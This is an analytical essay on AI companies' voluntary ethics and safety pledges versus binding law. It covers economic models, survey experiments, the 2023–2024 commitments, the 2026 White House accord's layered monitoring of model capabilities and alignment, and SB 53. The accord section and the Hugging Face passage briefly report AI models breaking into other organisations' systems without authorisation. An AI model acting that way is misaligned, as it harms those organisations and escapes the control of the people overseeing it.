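The promise may have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, so the principles may not have been decisive. Still, the withdrawal is some evidence against the strongest form of the no-constraint premise, that such rules never change what companies do.

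On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google could make this change without anyone's permission. Legislators can also weaken a statute, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but they must vote in public, and the old rule binds everyone until they do.

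AlgorithmWatch makes the best case for public promises, arguing that a vow to follow ethics guidelines "is not meaningless" because employees, advocacy organisations and academics can try to hold the company to it. At Google, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 saying that military contracts went against the company's AI principles. Google deleted its 2018 promise nine months later. Journalists noticed the same day, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch condemned the change within days. They could criticise the deletion only because Google had made the promise. But the protests did not bring the promise back, and the critics had no court or regulator to turn to.

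### How a modest measure could displace a law

Economists and political scientists argue that voluntary measures can displace law even if nobody is deceived. To win a law, campaigners have to raise money, recruit supporters and press legislators, perhaps for years, and they may still fail. When an industry takes a modest voluntary step, a law would bring less additional benefit, but campaigning for it would take as much money and effort as before. Some campaigners therefore stop, and legislators hear less demand for a law.

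For example, suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm, all of which a law would prevent. A campaign for the law costs 40 units and has a 50% chance of getting it passed. The industry is considering a voluntary measure that would prevent 30 units of harm if every firm joined and 15 if half did.

| | No measure | Half the firms join | All firms join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the measure prevents | 0 | 15 | 30 |
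| Further harm that a law would prevent | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Expected gain from a campaign | 50 | 42.5 | 35 |
| Cost of the campaign | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Is a campaign worthwhile? | Yes | Yes, just | No |

If all firms join the voluntary measure, the campaigners give up and the public gets 30 units of protection. Without the measure, a campaign would have brought 50 units on average, but only 10 after subtracting its cost. A voluntary measure that displaces a campaign can therefore leave people better off overall if the measure works and campaigning is expensive.

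An empty pledge could also displace law, but only if campaigners believed it worked. The critique's claims that pledges don't constrain companies and that they displace law are therefore in tension. The less a pledge constrains companies, the more mistaken people must be about it for it to displace law.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* builds a fuller model of this kind, in which activists can also boycott a firm. Without a public regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the firm, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to obtain it. With a regulator present, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, and activists boycott to make public rules more likely. The published version (2017) notes that the model's predictions fit the greater use of self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe. Many other differences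 between the two could explain this pattern. The model suggests that a wave of voluntary principles may be a sign that companies expect regulation, rather than evidence that they have prevented it.

### Experiments with voters, activists and officials

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) directly tested whether private regulation displaces public regulation, using American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Their *Supporting Information* describes two groups of activists. The first was 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation, who completed a survey in late 2013. The second was 1,722 people who responded to an email in February 2014, out of 10,710 who had signed an online climate petition.

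The questions covered bluefin tuna, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides that may harm bees, plastic packaging and wind turbines. On cars, the researchers first asked people whether they favoured a federal rule requiring every new car to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then asked again, this time telling people to suppose that all car companies had voluntarily agreed to reach a lower figure. For some people the figure was 50, and for others it was 40, close to the average the law already required. In another scenario, only half of the companies had agreed.

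Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the stricter government rule. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw this effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. The published article reports that the effects were strongest when all the companies joined, which allows for a weaker effect from partial programmes.

This is good evidence that voluntary action can reduce demand for law, including among the officials who might write it. It is less clearly evidence about ethics washing. Respondents had to suppose that the companies had really taken the steps, so they did not have to judge whether a promise was sincere. A person who wants cleaner cars could also reasonably care less about a 60-mile-per-gallon rule once every car gets 50.

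A voluntary measure might instead increase demand for law by alerting people to a problem. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) tested this prediction against the prediction that voluntary measures reduce demand for law, using two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They found that corporate announcements can raise public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation.

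The two findings may be compatible, because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would make the companies' own practice compulsory, while Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about rules that went well beyond what the companies had offered. So a voluntary standard could make it easier to pass a law at the same level and harder to pass a stricter one. If this holds for AI, the EU guidelines could have helped to turn human oversight into a legal duty while making bans harder to pass. The EU did eventually ban social scoring, so any such effect on bans was limited.

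Critics of ethics washing usually hope that exposing an empty promise will revive support for regulation. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this in late 2019 with 2,112 Swiss citizens of voting age. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to reduce emissions. A third group read the same text as the second, followed by a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

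The accusation changed what people thought of the companies. Those who read it rated the effectiveness of the voluntary measures 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. But their support for top-down regulation did not change significantly. Their support for compulsory reporting was only 0.16 points higher than among people who had read the companies' claims alone, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

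One reason may be that the companies' claims had not significantly reduced support for regulation in either industry, so there was little lost support to restore. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the displacement that Malhotra and colleagues found. Support for regulating disposable products was also high from the start, at 5.11 out of seven, which left limited room for it to rise. Kolcava concludes that organised petitions and campaigns are a better check on companies than shifts in general opinion. Critics who call a pledge "ethics washing" may likewise convince people that it is hollow without convincing them to demand a law.

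### How far the results carry over to AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading an AI company's pledge changes people's support for AI legislation. The displacement effect may be weaker than in the environmental experiments. People can understand a promise of 50 miles per gallon and check whether cars achieve it, but there is no agreed measure of fairness. Displacement was also strongest when a whole industry had joined one programme, whereas the first AI principles came from many organisations, each with its own text. Joint safety commitments by the leading AI companies are closer to an industry-wide programme.

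Attitudes to technology companies also vary with the issue. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports a 2024 survey in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, in which majorities wanted online platforms, not governments, to be responsible for content rules. They also wanted the platforms to do more. People may see government control of speech as a danger in itself, so they may feel differently about rules for AI in hiring or policing.

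The closest study of AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025, showing them pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asking which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

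People in seven countries preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but preferred government to company control by only about three. The preference for government appeared in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference either. So the public strongly supports regulating AI but cares less about who does it, which may make it easier for companies to offer self-regulation as the answer.

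Whether voluntary pledges weaken demand for law may depend on how dangerous people think AI is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that trust in companies no longer predicted support for stronger AI regulation once the analysis included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation after accounting for perceived risk and other factors, but they found that people who saw AI as risky supported regulation more. These are correlations, but they suggest that a pledge would weaken demand for law mainly by making AI seem safer. A pledge that describes catastrophic dangers and promises protection against them could instead increase that demand by making AI seem riskier.

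## Safety commitments by AI companies as a test of the critique

The leading AI companies now talk much more about safety than about ethics. Their main promises are safety commitments, which are public statements of how they will test, secure or hold back their most capable ("frontier") models. Outsiders can check these commitments more easily than a pledge to be fair, because many specify a document the company will publish or a test it will run.

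### From "ethics" to "safety"

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) traced this vocabulary at OpenAI through 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted related words such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" together, then read the passages that mentioned ethics.

Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it just once. In 2024 the website mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times and ethics seven times. The article that used "ethics" most announced a new compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word appeared in 17% of research publications, and two of the three publications that used it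 most had co-authors from outside the company.

Wilfley and colleagues report finding "significant ethics washing", but their word counts can't show that because they did not compare the words with what OpenAI did. The counts can also mislead. Use of "policy" on the website peaked in 2017, when the word mostly meant the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions.

The study better supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI's public statements came to focus on testing, risk and compliance and said little about justice or the effects of AI on workers. A company that decides which harms count as "safety" has some of the freedom that Floridi described as ethics shopping. It may keep every safety commitment without addressing other harms.

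### How companies kept the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have experts attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Nine more companies joined later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

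Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means the company disclosed nothing that earned a point. It might still guard its weights well, and it has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. So the scores measure how far outsiders can verify the promises, not whether the companies kept them. The higher scores are some evidence against the no-constraint premise, although companies may have done part of this work even without the promises.

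The commitments did not prevent binding rules at first. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments remained in place.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework naming the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The number of signatories later grew to 20, while *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counted 12 companies with a published policy of this kind.

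Google had published a framework, but in March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing the document that described the model's safety tests. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the accusation had no consequences for the company beyond some bad publicity.

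Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back training unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

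OpenAI's clause is the best argument in this field for the remedy premise. A company that is sincere about safety may still fear losing to one that isn't, so the least careful competitor can lower everyone's standards. A law that binds all of them removes that excuse, at least within its jurisdiction.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed a new set of commitments. Trump published the document on his social network as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" here means AI and is Trump's preferred term for it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the same document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

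The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
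- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies had practical reasons to promise this. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal checks may therefore fail even when staff notice the danger. The outside auditor and the board committee would give staff another way to raise such warnings, but the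 warnings would still stay within the company.

The accord sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that when reporters asked about misuse, Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The commission might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, but a statement of what companies "should" do is a weak basis for a case.

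The White House accord carries no legal duties, but companies that break the EU's rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Meta's choices suggest that this difference matters to companies. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, citing legal uncertainty, but it signed the White House accord.

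Judged by Wagner's six criteria for serious ethics, the accord does best on oversight:

| Criterion | What the accord provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a stake takes part | An agreement between six companies and the White House | No |
| Independent outsiders oversee the work | An external auditor or evaluator | On paper |
| The organisation is open about its decisions | Reports to a committee of the company's own board | Only internally |
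| Its standards are stable and it justifies them | Regular meetings at which the companies will set standards | Not yet |
| Its ethics does not replace rights | Controls on dangerous capabilities, with no mention of rights | Hard to judge |
| It explains how its commitments relate to law | A remark that codifying the steps may eventually make sense | In part |

The entry on standards matters most for the control premise. The government may have pressed for the accord, but the signatories will decide among themselves what counts as an adequate control, and even a strict auditor can only test a company against that standard. In August the White House had already met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies about rules for frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with such arrangements.

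Defenders can reply that the realistic alternative was no new national rule. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions open. Six competitors accepted outside audits in principle on one day, which no bill in Congress had achieved. Trump's own defence was weaker, because he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

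Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because companies make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. A board can learn about those consequences from an audit, but an audit doesn't make the company bear them. Existing law can already hold companies liable to a small extent. For example, OpenAI faces a class action in California after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

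### Did the accord displace a law?

On the day of the signing, Democratic Senator Mark Warner sought unanimous consent in the Senate for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Republican Senator Ted Cruz made the single objection needed to defeat the request, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). At first glance, this seems to fit the displacement premise, since a voluntary pledge went ahead at the White House while a bill was blocked in the Senate.

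But the obstacles existed before the accord. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that senators disagreed about how far to go. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November elections.

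Cruz may have objected to protect his own bill, or because he disliked Warner's. Even without his objection, Warner's bill would still have needed approval from the House and from a president who opposed such laws.

The refusal to legislate may instead have produced the accord. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He said technology had overtaken the House's earlier proposals and agreement was hard to find. This resembles Wagner's description of politicians who are unable or unwilling to regulate and choose a softer option.

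The accord could still make a later law harder to pass. It covers most of the leading American developers, and in the environmental experiments voluntary measures reduced demand for law most when a whole industry joined. But the accord does not include the Chinese companies, or Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined the 2023 commitments. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If legislators cite this claim as a reason not to act, critics will have evidence they now lack that voluntary commitments displace regulation.

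Some signatories described the accord differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. The same day, news reports said that Anthropic's investor prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and people who believe that warning may well want more than an audit. The recent hacking incidents also make it hard for a pledge to reassure anyone for long.

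### When promises become law

California shows how a voluntary commitment can lead to a binding one. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

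Several of these companies had first written such frameworks voluntarily and had promised them at Seoul. SB 53 added penalties for breaking those promises but left most of their content unspecified. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement might tempt companies to promise less, and a $1 million penalty is small for the largest of them. Still, a regulator can now ask whether a company kept its promises, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

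In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with these state duties if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This comes close to what Floridi calls ethics lobbying, since an agreement with an agency could be voluntary and would have replaced a legal duty. Newsom signed the bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, in September.

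By 2026 some companies were asking for national law as well. On 2 June, a day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of its proposals, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. In mid-September, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that industry warnings were meeting political resistance in Washington. The simplest form of the critique predicts the opposite, with governments ready to regulate and companies holding them off.

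Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Critics answer that such companies want to write the law themselves. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence.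 The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Sacks, from the other side of the debate, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Escaping law and shaping it are different aims, and showing each one requires different evidence. A company that wants to escape law offers a pledge to prevent a statute, whereas one that wants to shape law accepts a statute and tries to control its terms, which it can do through ordinary lobbying without any ethics code. Anthropic's draft would have created some legal duties, so it is evidence of shaping and doesn't fit the claim that companies use promises to avoid all binding rules. It supports Viljoen's warning that industry can capture law as well as ethics.

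Shaping regulation can, however, turn into a partial escape from it. Suppose a state requires a company to publish its safety tests and lets the attorney general fine it for breaches. A federal law then cancels that duty and allows action only against an imminent catastrophe. The company now has a national statute to obey, but fewer of its everyday decisions carry a legal risk. Senate negotiators faced the same trade-off in their own draft, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether such a law tightens or loosens the constraints on AI companies depends on which state duties it removes, and Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part of its draft.
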